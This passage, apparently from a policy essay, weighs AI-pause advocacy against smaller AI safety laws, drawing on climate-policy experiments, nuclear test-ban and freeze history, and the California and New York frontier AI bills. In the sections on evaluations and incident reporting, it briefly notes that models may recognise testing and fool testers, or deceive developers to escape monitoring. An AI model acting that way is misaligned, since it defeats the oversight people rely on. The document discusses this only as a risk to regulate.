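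Leicht also worried that organised support would look fake. Earlier in 2025, 99 senators had voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. He credits the vote partly to lawmakers' belief that opposition to the ban was spontaneous. If safety funders had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, the ban's supporters could have dismissed angry calls as a paid campaign.

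He also expected a movement to get stuck on outdated demands. A campaign for road safety can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Supporters might treat a necessary change of policy as betrayal, or drift towards causes that are easier to explain. He preferred groups that represent a particular constituency, such as Encode, which represents young people.

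The worry about fake support seems the strongest of these, because it applies even to a well-behaved movement, but it's also the easiest to reduce. PauseAI can name its donors and let local members speak for themselves, and its opponents will find it harder to dismiss a teacher who writes to her own senator. As for respectability, the heads of the leading AI companies still endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, after a year of larger protests. They might have done so sooner without the protests, but nothing suggests it.

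The worst case for any movement is violence by someone connected with it. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto listing the home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over about two years.

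PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Anyone can join a public server, and 34 messages don't show that PauseAI encouraged him. But a lobbyist could use the connection alone to discredit the group. It also takes little to alarm a respectable organisation. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to run public engagement, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

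It is hard to judge from one case whether warnings of extinction make such attacks more likely. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified. Transformer argues that decades of climate warnings have not led to a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives, and that organising gives angry people something better to do. This is plausible, but climate change is slower, and few climate campaigners claim that it will kill everyone within years. Groups that make that claim about AI have more reason to watch their own forums and to explain why an attack would be wrong and would not stop AI development.

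Simpson's results do not make a case for violence either. The experiments found a slight rise in survey ratings for people who had no part in it, and no gain of that kind could justify attacking anyone. In the AI case, the public also linked the suspect to a group that campaigns lawfully, so the two were not clearly separated as they were in the experiments.

Polls that autumn showed no sign of lasting damage to public support, since majorities still wanted AI to slow down. The attack could have done more harm in private by making legislators less willing to meet PauseAI or anyone who resembled it.

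### Whether it is deceptive to hide a wish for a pause

Separating these roles protects moderates, but it also tempts people who want a pause to pretend that they don't. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of doing this. They had met many people who thought AI development should stop but considered that infeasible, so they promoted milder policies and kept their real view quiet. Leahy and Gabe wrote that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

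They also thought it was bad strategy. When they told politicians and investors that development should stop, people answered that most safety experts disagreed. Companies could then present responsible scaling policies as the sensible middle position and a moratorium as a fringe one.

They describe a collective action problem. Suppose 60 of 100 experts want a pause, but each expects to lose access by saying so, and only 10 speak up. A senator who asks around will conclude that nine in ten experts see no need for a pause. Silence is prudent for each expert, but their combined silence makes a pause look far less respectable than it is. A joint statement helps because everyone takes the risk at once, which was part of the Center for AI Safety's aim with its 2023 statement.

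One commenter objected that Leahy and Gabe had used the word "lying" too broadly, since somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another pointed out that many of the silent experts may not want a pause, in which case Leahy and Gabe are mistaking disagreement for dishonesty.

The minimum-wage example seems right about asking for a small law, but not every way of asking is honest. A lobbyist who says an audit bill would make AI safe, while believing that only a pause could, is deceiving the legislator about what the legislator needs to know, and so is one who dodges a direct question. A commenter cited a 2023 Senate hearing in which Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about his past warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and linked the warning to jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his answer, and another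 witness, Gary Marcus, then told the senators that jobs were not Altman's worst fear.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made a more practical case for plain speaking in 2025. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to take the danger of extinction seriously if advocates present it as a serious and obvious problem than if they sound embarrassed about it. He has acted on this with a book tour, a speech at a protest in San Francisco and a meeting with Sanders. ControlAI's success with British lawmakers fits his view, since the group openly asks for a prohibition. But politicians who agree to a briefing on superintelligence are probably more receptive than average, and nobody has compared a blunt briefing with a cautious one.

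Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research defends the other role. Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, means by a moderate someone who tries to get AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures. Such a person argues with well-informed staff who notice weak claims, makes specific requests, and sees whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address people who know little about AI, so they have to be attention-grabbing and get less correction. He thinks this makes radicals' reasoning worse over time. (It need not always, since PauseAI has run a campaign about specific testing commitments that it accused Google DeepMind of breaking.)

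Shlegeris agrees that moderates can become too friendly with companies, and he does not claim to have shown that moderates have the better strategy. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that moderates select for beliefs that sound reasonable. He cited experts associated with Open Philanthropy who, a few years earlier, had predicted human-level AI around 2050 and estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Another commenter replied that a person can use moderate strategies without holding moderate beliefs.

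A moderate can sometimes be candid without losing access, at least to people who already know the arguments. Shlegeris, for example, describes AI companies in the same public post as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world", and he still works with their staff. He also values being able to say most of his provocative things in private to the people who need to hear them. Leahy and Gabe would answer that keeping these views private leaves voters and legislators with the wrong idea of what experts believe.

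An inside group doesn't have to open every meeting by calling for a pause, but it needs to avoid claiming that a small law is enough, and to answer truthfully when asked what policy it would ideally want. A lobbyist could say, "We'd like an international pause. This bill won't produce one, but it would give the government people who can test these systems." Some legislators will lose interest when they hear that. They would probably react worse if they learned it from an opponent, who can find the group's donors and its staff's old posts in an afternoon.

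## Whether partial wins help or hinder stronger ones

The case for working on smaller laws depends partly on whether they make a pause more likely. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, could think of cases where a strong law followed a weak one and others where none did. When one did follow, a change in public attitudes might have produced both laws.

### How one law affects the next

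Besides providing an agency and evidence, a weak law can build political support for a later pause. Campaigners who have won once have a list of supporters and some friendly legislators to start from next time. A politician who used to think any regulation would ruin the industry can see that this law didn't.

The same law can also make stronger ones harder to pass, even if nobody thinks it has solved the problem. Legislators who have spent a year negotiating over AI may not want to reopen the subject, and they can ask why the country needs more rules when it already has some. Companies hire compliance staff, learn which reports satisfy the regulator, and then defend the existing rules as the sensible alternative to stricter ones.

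Several of these effects can happen at once. For example, an agency might be collecting good evidence for a pause while the public loses interest in one.

### Carbon taxes and green nudges

The most relevant experiments are about climate policy. In 2019, the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a mild policy reduces support for a strong one. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The mild one was a nudge, which steers people without restricting their choices. It would require electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out.

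In the basic design, half of the participants could only accept or reject the tax. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. Later experiments instead varied which policy people considered first.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or considered first | Support with the nudge on offer, or considered first |
|---|---|---|
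| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 2, tax described briefly | 72% | 63%* |
| 2, costs to households spelled out | 46% | 38%* |
| 3, costs to households spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| 4 | 61% | 43% |
| 5, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 6 | 70% | 60%* |

*Difference not statistically significant on its own.

Support for the tax fell in every experiment, with a pooled drop of 0.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The third experiment also offered some participants a nudge about retirement savings instead. This had no effect on support for the tax, so the drop was not simply due to reluctance to pass two policies at once. More than half of the graduates in the fifth experiment had held jobs that influenced public policy, and support fell among them too.

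The effect ran in only one direction. In the fourth experiment, about 86% of people supported the nudge whether or not they had considered the tax first. If AI policy works the same way, campaigners can make the case for a pause before mentioning an audit bill without reducing support for the bill.

Two short pieces of information removed the effect. In the sixth experiment, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72% when people learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, and to 73% when they learned that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge hardly changed. A lobbyist could therefore probably tell legislators that an audit law would not be enough and still keep their votes for it.

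People made these hypothetical choices in a few minutes, whereas a real law affects the next one over years, after people have seen how well it works. A carbon tax also costs voters money directly. The downsides of a pause are harder for most people to see, so they may feel less need for a painless substitute. The AI Policy Institute's survey does suggest a similar effect, since a ban lost most of its support when mandatory standards were the alternative. But respondents had to choose between the two policies, which exaggerates how much one displaces the other.

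### Climate policies that became stricter

In practice, climate policy has sometimes developed in the opposite way. In a 2017 article, Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner pointed out that California and the European Union promoted clean energy technologies before they put a price on carbon. The early policies made these technologies cheaper and created businesses that wanted stricter climate policy, which made carbon pricing easier to pass. They also warn that such businesses can hold on to subsidies they no longer need. But these are only two cases, both with unusually strong support for climate action, so we can't tell from them whether the early policies caused the later ones.

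Who gains from the first policy may explain the difference from the experiments. The nudge created no group that would profit from a carbon tax, but a subsidy for solar panels did. AI auditors would gain from stricter audits but lose much of their business in a pause, because their income comes from companies that keep developing AI. An audit law could therefore create an industry that lobbies for better audits and against a pause. Makers of chip-tracking equipment would have the opposite interest, because a treaty would bring them customers.

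### Small requests and large ones

Psychologists have long studied the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Dickens considered the most rigorous research relevant to his question to be a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, which combined the results of many studies. It found mixed evidence, some of it suggesting the opposite effect.

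*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis from the following year, found a correlation of only 0.17 between receiving a small request first and agreeing to a large one, even under the best conditions. In a study where half of all participants agreed to the large request, that would mean about 58% of those who had first received a small one agreed, compared with 42% of the rest. On the same scale, the effect in the carbon-tax experiments was about 0.15 in the opposite direction. Ferguson (2024) found that a good deed led reliably to further good deeds only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests that benefited others. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, explains that results vary so much because agreeing once can make people see themselves as supporters of a cause, while a second request can make them feel pushed.

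Pause campaigners may hope for the reverse, known as the door-in-the-face effect, in which people who have just refused a large request are more likely to agree to a smaller one. The 1984 meta-analysis put this effect at 0.15, but only when the second request followed quickly. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found a correlation of 0.126 with what people said they would do. The correlation with what they actually did was 0.052, which could easily be due to chance. Rejecting a pause in spring is therefore unlikely to make a senator support an audit bill in autumn.

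In all these studies, one person responds to two requests. A legislature's membership changes, and its members bargain over laws and hear from lobbyists between votes. The findings may therefore help predict what one senator will do after sponsoring a transparency bill, but they are very little help in predicting what Congress will do.

### The 1963 test ban

In the 1950s, Americans feared nuclear tests as well as nuclear war, because open-air tests spread radioactive fallout. By 1959, radioactive strontium was appearing in wheat and milk, and 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

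Many people welcomed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as the first step towards disarmament. But *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. This comparison exaggerates the change, since the earlier period included a temporary halt in testing. The paper also describes how both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons, and how the United States developed missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets.

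Meanwhile, the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

The usual rival explanation is the Vietnam War, but the decline began too early for the war to have started it. In January 1964, more than a year before the war's major escalation, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* wrote that public concern had already faded. Vietnam did later take over the peace movement. In July 1966, the board of SANE, the leading test-ban group, put nuclear disarmament and testing ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Three years later, 63% of Americans named Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and 2% named nuclear war.

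His three reasons were the treaty, the end of the Cuban missile crisis, and better relations with the Soviet Union. The last two had made nuclear war less likely, so some of the relief was reasonable. Boyer adds that enthusiasm for nuclear power improved the atom's public image, and that the theory of deterrence made huge arsenals seem stable. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* also mentions exhaustion after a decade of campaigning. The treaty did not end protest everywhere. Anti-nuclear marches drew about 200,000 people in 13 countries in the spring of 1962, and half a million in 20 countries by 1964.

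The best evidence that the treaty itself mattered comes from Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group that attracted many former test-ban activists. Its 1963 manifesto cited the treaty as a sign that the Kennedy administration understood the need to avoid nuclear war, and the group turned to other causes. Its members might otherwise have organised a campaign against underground tests.

Moving the tests underground also removed the part of the danger that ordinary people could notice. Boyer argues that nuclear weapons then came to seem remote and unreal. The treaty probably contributed a good deal to the decline, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the wider thaw in the Cold War.

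None of this proves that campaigners should have opposed the treaty. It greatly reduced fallout, and a complete ban may not have been available. The superpowers had failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept only three.

### The nuclear freeze

The next large American campaign began with one sweeping demand in 1980, when the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982 and that voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums that autumn. Polls found about 72% support in 1982 and 1983.

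Opponents of the nuclear freeze answered with smaller steps. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, President Reagan announced talks on reductions and backed a rival resolution from two senators that would freeze weapons only after the United States and the Soviet Union had reduced them to equal levels. In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected the freeze 204 to 202 and passed an alternative resolution like the one Reagan backed. The House approved a freeze the following May, 278 to 149, but only after opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. The Senate set the freeze aside 58 to 40. Some moderate senators instead proposed a "build-down", in which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one.

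The House resolution was not binding, so members could vote for a freeze and still pay for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In December 1983, the campaign changed its approach and asked Congress to cut off money for testing and deploying certain weapons if the Soviet Union also stopped. As a result, it lost many supporters in Congress, who had backed a general statement but would not vote against a particular missile.

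Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes White House memos from 1982 on how to defeat or co-opt the nuclear freeze campaign. One aide argued that the administration could win over much of the movement only by adopting the word "freeze" itself. In 1983, Reagan announced a plan for missile defences, which gave him his own answer to the fear of nuclear war. Maar concludes that the campaign's success undermined it, because politicians used its popularity to win elections and then compromised on its demand.

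In *How to Save the World*, Meyer sees this as part of a general pattern in which movements shrink when political institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. A simple demand then seems less urgent, and the coalition behind it is harder to hold together. In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) adds that American government is particularly good at weakening movements this way, because it divides them by giving some challengers easy access and offering many separate places to take part. By the late 1980s, the nuclear freeze campaign had dropped out of public view.

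The freeze movement had still won something. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. That December, Congress held up money for the MX missile. According to Cockburn and Ridgeway's *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983), no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. Meyer notes that the government eventually built fewer MX missiles than it had planned. Later in the decade, Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated large reductions in nuclear weapons.

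Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves for those reductions. Wittner gives it a great deal, arguing that it pressured Reagan and that Western activists influenced Gorbachev's thinking. Meyer argues that the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control, which gave Gorbachev room for reform. But he also writes in *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026) that Gorbachev made the agreements possible. That seems the safer reading, since the talks had achieved little before Gorbachev took power in 1985.

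The smaller steps weakened the nuclear freeze campaign within about two years, and the arms control process they revived produced results only later, with help from an unusual Soviet leader. Advocates who expect superintelligence before 2030 can't count on having that long. They can ask legislators for a binding vote sooner than the freeze campaign did, since a politician who has only endorsed a pause in principle has given up very little.

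### What a pause would need from smaller AI laws

The partial test ban made the danger of nuclear weapons harder to see, and disagreement over inspections had prevented a complete ban. A smaller AI law is therefore most useful to a later pause when it keeps the danger of AI visible or helps governments check whether anyone is cheating. The five measures below differ greatly in how well they do this.

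Compute monitoring would contribute the most to a pause, which can't work unless governments know who has large numbers of advanced chips and what they are doing with them. Governments would need a register of chips and their owners, powers to inspect data centres, and some way to verify companies' reports about their training runs. The register should start early, because chips sold before it exists will be hard to find later. The threshold for monitoring also matters, because a law that began at 10²⁶ operations would miss training runs up to 10,000 times larger than the smallest runs MIRI's draft treaty would monitor. Few voters would notice a chip register, so it is unlikely to persuade them that the problem is solved.

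Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, could trigger a conditional pause and provide the evidence for ending it. For this to work, independent testers would need access to a model before the company used it internally as well as before its release, and a regulator would need the power to stop development. Dickens warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that a system able to kill everyone could also fool its testers. A pass might then reassure people when they should be worried. Testers could reduce this danger by publishing what they were unable to rule out, much as the carbon-tax researchers told participants how small the nudge's effect would be.

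Incident reporting could keep the danger in view. If companies had to publish serious incidents promptly, including near misses and failures inside the company, campaigners and legislators would have new evidence to discuss between elections. Confidential reports to an agency would help officials but do much less for public attention. A pause would also need consistent definitions from year to year, so that a change in the reporting form isn't mistaken for a rise in incidents. Dickens thinks incident reporting is less promising than evaluations because it depends on luck, since there may be no incident before a disaster, or nobody may notice it.

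Whistleblower protection would help governments discover secret training during a pause, when chip monitoring might miss a hidden cluster. The protection has to cover more than reports of illegal acts, because a dangerous training run may be legal until a pause becomes law. It should also cover contractors and data-centre workers, who may be the first to notice unusual activity. Under a treaty, whistleblowers would need a safe way to contact international inspectors as well as their own government. Hardly anyone will think that protecting employees has made AI safe, so this measure is unlikely to weaken support for a pause.

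Published safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks, would contribute the least. Dickens worries that a law requiring companies to follow their frameworks might encourage them to write weak ones. The frameworks can also make a company look well prepared, and that kind of reassurance weakened both nuclear campaigns. They would be more useful to a pause if the law made each company state, in terms an outsider could check, what result would make it stop training and what evidence would let it continue. Legislators could later apply the strictest of those conditions to every company.

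## Deciding which compromises to accept

Advocates can rarely choose these measures one by one. A legislature offers them a whole bill, often weaker than the one they started with, and they have to support it, oppose it or stay neutral. Lawmakers in California and New York have written three such bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable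 risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. If the finished model posed such a risk, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The bill also covered companies that operate computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which could reach the training threshold in about 12 days at full speed. These companies would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. This part of the bill came closest to the compute monitoring that a pause would need.

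Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), contains no duty of reasonable care and no ban on risky releases, and it does not require a shutdown capability, outside audits or checks on customers of computing clusters. It mainly requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents.

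New York's RAISE Act started out much closer to SB 1047. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required yearly audits, protected employees who raised concerns, and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Fines could reach 5% of what a developer spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15% for repeat violations. The legislature then replaced these percentages with limits of $10 million and $30 million. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* shows that the bill both houses passed in June no longer required audits but kept the ban.

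Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the table uses the amended text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

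| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force from January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, safety protocol, yearly outside audit | Publish and follow a framework, and publish a report with each new model | As in SB 53, plus register with a new state office and help pay for it |
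| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
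| Enforcement | Attorney General, who could also seek damages and court orders | Attorney General | Attorney General, with the new office handling registration |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the fine. But SB 1047's large fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, California can fine a company just for failing to publish its framework.

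SB 53 also narrowed what counts as an incident. SB 1047 would have required a report within three days if somebody stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. Both laws still require a report when a model deceives its developer outside a test to escape monitoring and this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers would not have to report most other near misses to the state.

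### What opponents said about extinction

SB 1047 lists weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by poorly supervised models, and never mentions extinction. Some opponents attacked the idea of extinction anyway. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms people could already see.

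Other critics accepted much of the danger. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) responds to three writers who agreed that AI could cause large disasters but still opposed SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. They objected to vague terms, underfunded state enforcement and the burden on smaller developers. In his veto message, Newsom also accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he argued that a law based only on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. Leaving extinction out of SB 1047 therefore did not protect it from people who dismissed the risk or answer the objections of people who took catastrophe seriously.

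The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the official sponsors of SB 53. None of them was campaigning for a pause, but Dickens, who favours much stronger measures, also thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act worth endorsing.

### Two lessons from the veto

Legislators in California and New York were willing to pass stricter AI bills than their governors would accept. The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Kris Yotam wiki's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That was six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto in the Assembly, and three more than needed in the Senate. New York's legislature also passed the ban on risky releases, before Hochul insisted on changes. One lesson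 that people in AI safety drew from the SB 1047 veto is that a bill has to shrink to become law, and both later laws did pass only after losing their strictest parts. But since the main obstacle in both states was the governor, advocates might have gained more by making a veto politically damaging than by weakening the bill in advance.

Some pause supporters draw the opposite lesson. They argue that SB 1047 was already the kind of moderate bill that insiders recommend, and that AI companies fought it as hard as they would have fought a much stronger one. They conclude that advocates gain little by moderating their demands and should ask for what they really want.

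SB 53 is evidence against this. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, writes that the people he calls accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly with little regulation, "ultimately shrugged and accepted" it. But the law required little that was new, since according to its findings the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The RAISE Act required more when it first passed, and dropping the audits did not save the ban on risky releases. The later amendments did not win over the industry either, which still opposed Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly, when he ran for Congress.

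Asking for less seems to have helped only once a bill required little more than companies were already doing. When a bill requires more than that, removing one clause may not reduce the opposition much, so an advocate who is going to fight for audits might as well also ask for a power to block releases. But three bills are too few to establish a general rule, and what is politically possible can change. Both states dropped audits in 2025, yet a year later a bipartisan draft in Congress included them.

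### Giving up state laws for federal ones

That draft included the usual concession, preemption of state laws. AI companies dislike having to follow different rules in different states, while safety advocates have had more success in the states than in Congress, so each side has something to trade.

Leicht argued for such a bargain after California passed SB 53 and before the 2026 midterms. His main reason, which was also his worry about pause bills, was that safety provisions may be the first to be dropped when a broad coalition bargains. Unions and child safety groups had readily joined safety advocates against a ban on state AI laws because it threatened laws each of them wanted, but they would have much less reason to fight for a clause on frontier models.

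Leicht thought the industry's money made this more likely. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with $100 million. He thought it would struggle to defeat a popular child safety bill but could easily get an obscure clause removed from one. It could also frighten congressional offices out of meeting safety groups. He saw no point in waiting for the midterms, since the new Congress would not sit until January 2027 and would be more partisan.

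Under Leicht's deal, safety advocates would accept an end to some state laws, including laws on subjects other than frontier safety, in return for narrow but strong federal rules. The policy writer Dean Ball had already proposed a version that would write SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thought advocates would need more than that, such as light-touch testing of models before release.

His forecast has only partly held up. He saw no obvious way for frontier safety itself to become a prominent issue, but by autumn 2026 candidates were quoting warnings of extinction. He could still be right that negotiators will drop the most important clauses, since more public attention doesn't necessarily give safety advocates more influence over the details.

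In June 2025, Salib argued against giving up state laws while waiting for federal ones. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act. Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation, but thought critics should reject a decent state bill only if they could describe a better one and had reason to expect Congress to offer it. The Trump administration opposed safety regulation, and the ban would outlast the administration. No state had yet passed a law on catastrophic risk, so there was no conflict between state laws to fix. If one arose, Congress could override the laws then.

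Salib also predicted that states would find it easier to copy one another's laws than to write incompatible ones. New York did copy California, often word for word, which weakens the industry's complaint about conflicting rules. But New York gave up stronger provisions to do so. California's SB 53 gave Hochul a milder text to match, which helped to weaken New York's law within months.

Leicht and Salib disagree less than they appear to. Salib objects to giving up state laws in exchange for a federal law that may never pass, while Leicht wants a single statute to both displace the state laws and set the federal rules that replace them. An advocate could agree with both and still have to decide whether a particular federal bill offers enough in return.

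### The June 2026 draft

Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House made a concrete offer on 4 June 2026, when they released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Roll Call reported. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the group.

Under the House draft bill, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Those that didn't comply would face fines and court orders. The bill would also formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which writes voluntary standards, and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

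In return, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would spare general laws and rules about AI systems already in use, such as those on companion chatbots, but could override all three existing state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Leicht wanted safety advocates to gain federal rules largely at the expense of state laws on other subjects, but under this draft they would mostly be giving up their own state laws.

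House Democrats split over the draft. Their Commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, announced the same day that it could not support a draft that "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Trahan presented the draft as a balance between safety and innovation. Scott Peters, another of its Democratic backers, called it "an encouraging first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte.

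The draft divided even people who want smaller steps rather than a pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for much of what the draft contained, opposed the preemption, as did the AFL-CIO union federation and the American Civil Liberties Union. Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but thought her draft lacked the support to pass. He promised a framework by the end of the year, ready for a Democratic majority in 2027.

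Trahan and Lieu were both taking a risk. Trahan had Republican co-sponsors, but the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation instead. Lieu was counting on Democrats winning the House, and even then their bill would need Republican votes in the Senate. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan as a co-sponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill kept the audits and incident reports and again aimed for uniform national standards.

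### Four questions to ask of an offer

An advocate can judge an offer like this by asking four questions:

- Does it block stronger laws?
- Can officials tighten it without a new statute?
- Does it produce information that the public will see?
- Does accepting it require silence about a pause?

The amended RAISE Act and the June 2026 draft get quite different answers.

The RAISE Act does not stop New York or anyone else from passing stricter laws, whereas SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. The federal draft would block stricter state laws on AI development, presumably including a state pause on training. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the block would last until early 2030, and ControlAI thinks superintelligence could exist by then.

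The loss from preemption depends on what the states would otherwise have done. Suppose nationwide audits are worth 3 on some scale, and a stronger state law would be worth 5. If there is a 20% chance each year that a state would pass one, the chance over three years is 49%. The average loss from preemption is then about 2.4, and the deal is slightly better than no deal. If the yearly chance is 30%, the loss rises to about 3.3 and the deal is worse than no deal. The two governors' records suggest the lower figure, but the public mood in autumn 2026 is a reason to expect a higher one.

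Of the state bills, SB 1047 would have been the easiest to tighten later. A state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year and written binding rules for audits, subject to approval by a new nine-member board. SB 53 only lets a state department recommend new definitions to the legislature. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, those models will fall outside the law until legislators act. The RAISE Act has the same fixed threshold, but its new office can write rules and add reporting or publication requirements. The act does not give the office power to stop a release.

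The federal draft goes further in one respect, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards by rule. But it would not require the secretary to set them, so one who dislikes regulation could set none while the state laws remained suspended.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The public will learn much less about incidents. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the first annual summary, with anonymised totals, is not due until 2028. Companies must also assess the risks of models they use only internally, but they send summaries of those assessments to the state in confidence. Under the federal draft, companies would also publish their plans but send incident reports to regulators. Campaigners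 could ask for a public account of each serious incident within a few weeks, with sensitive details removed.

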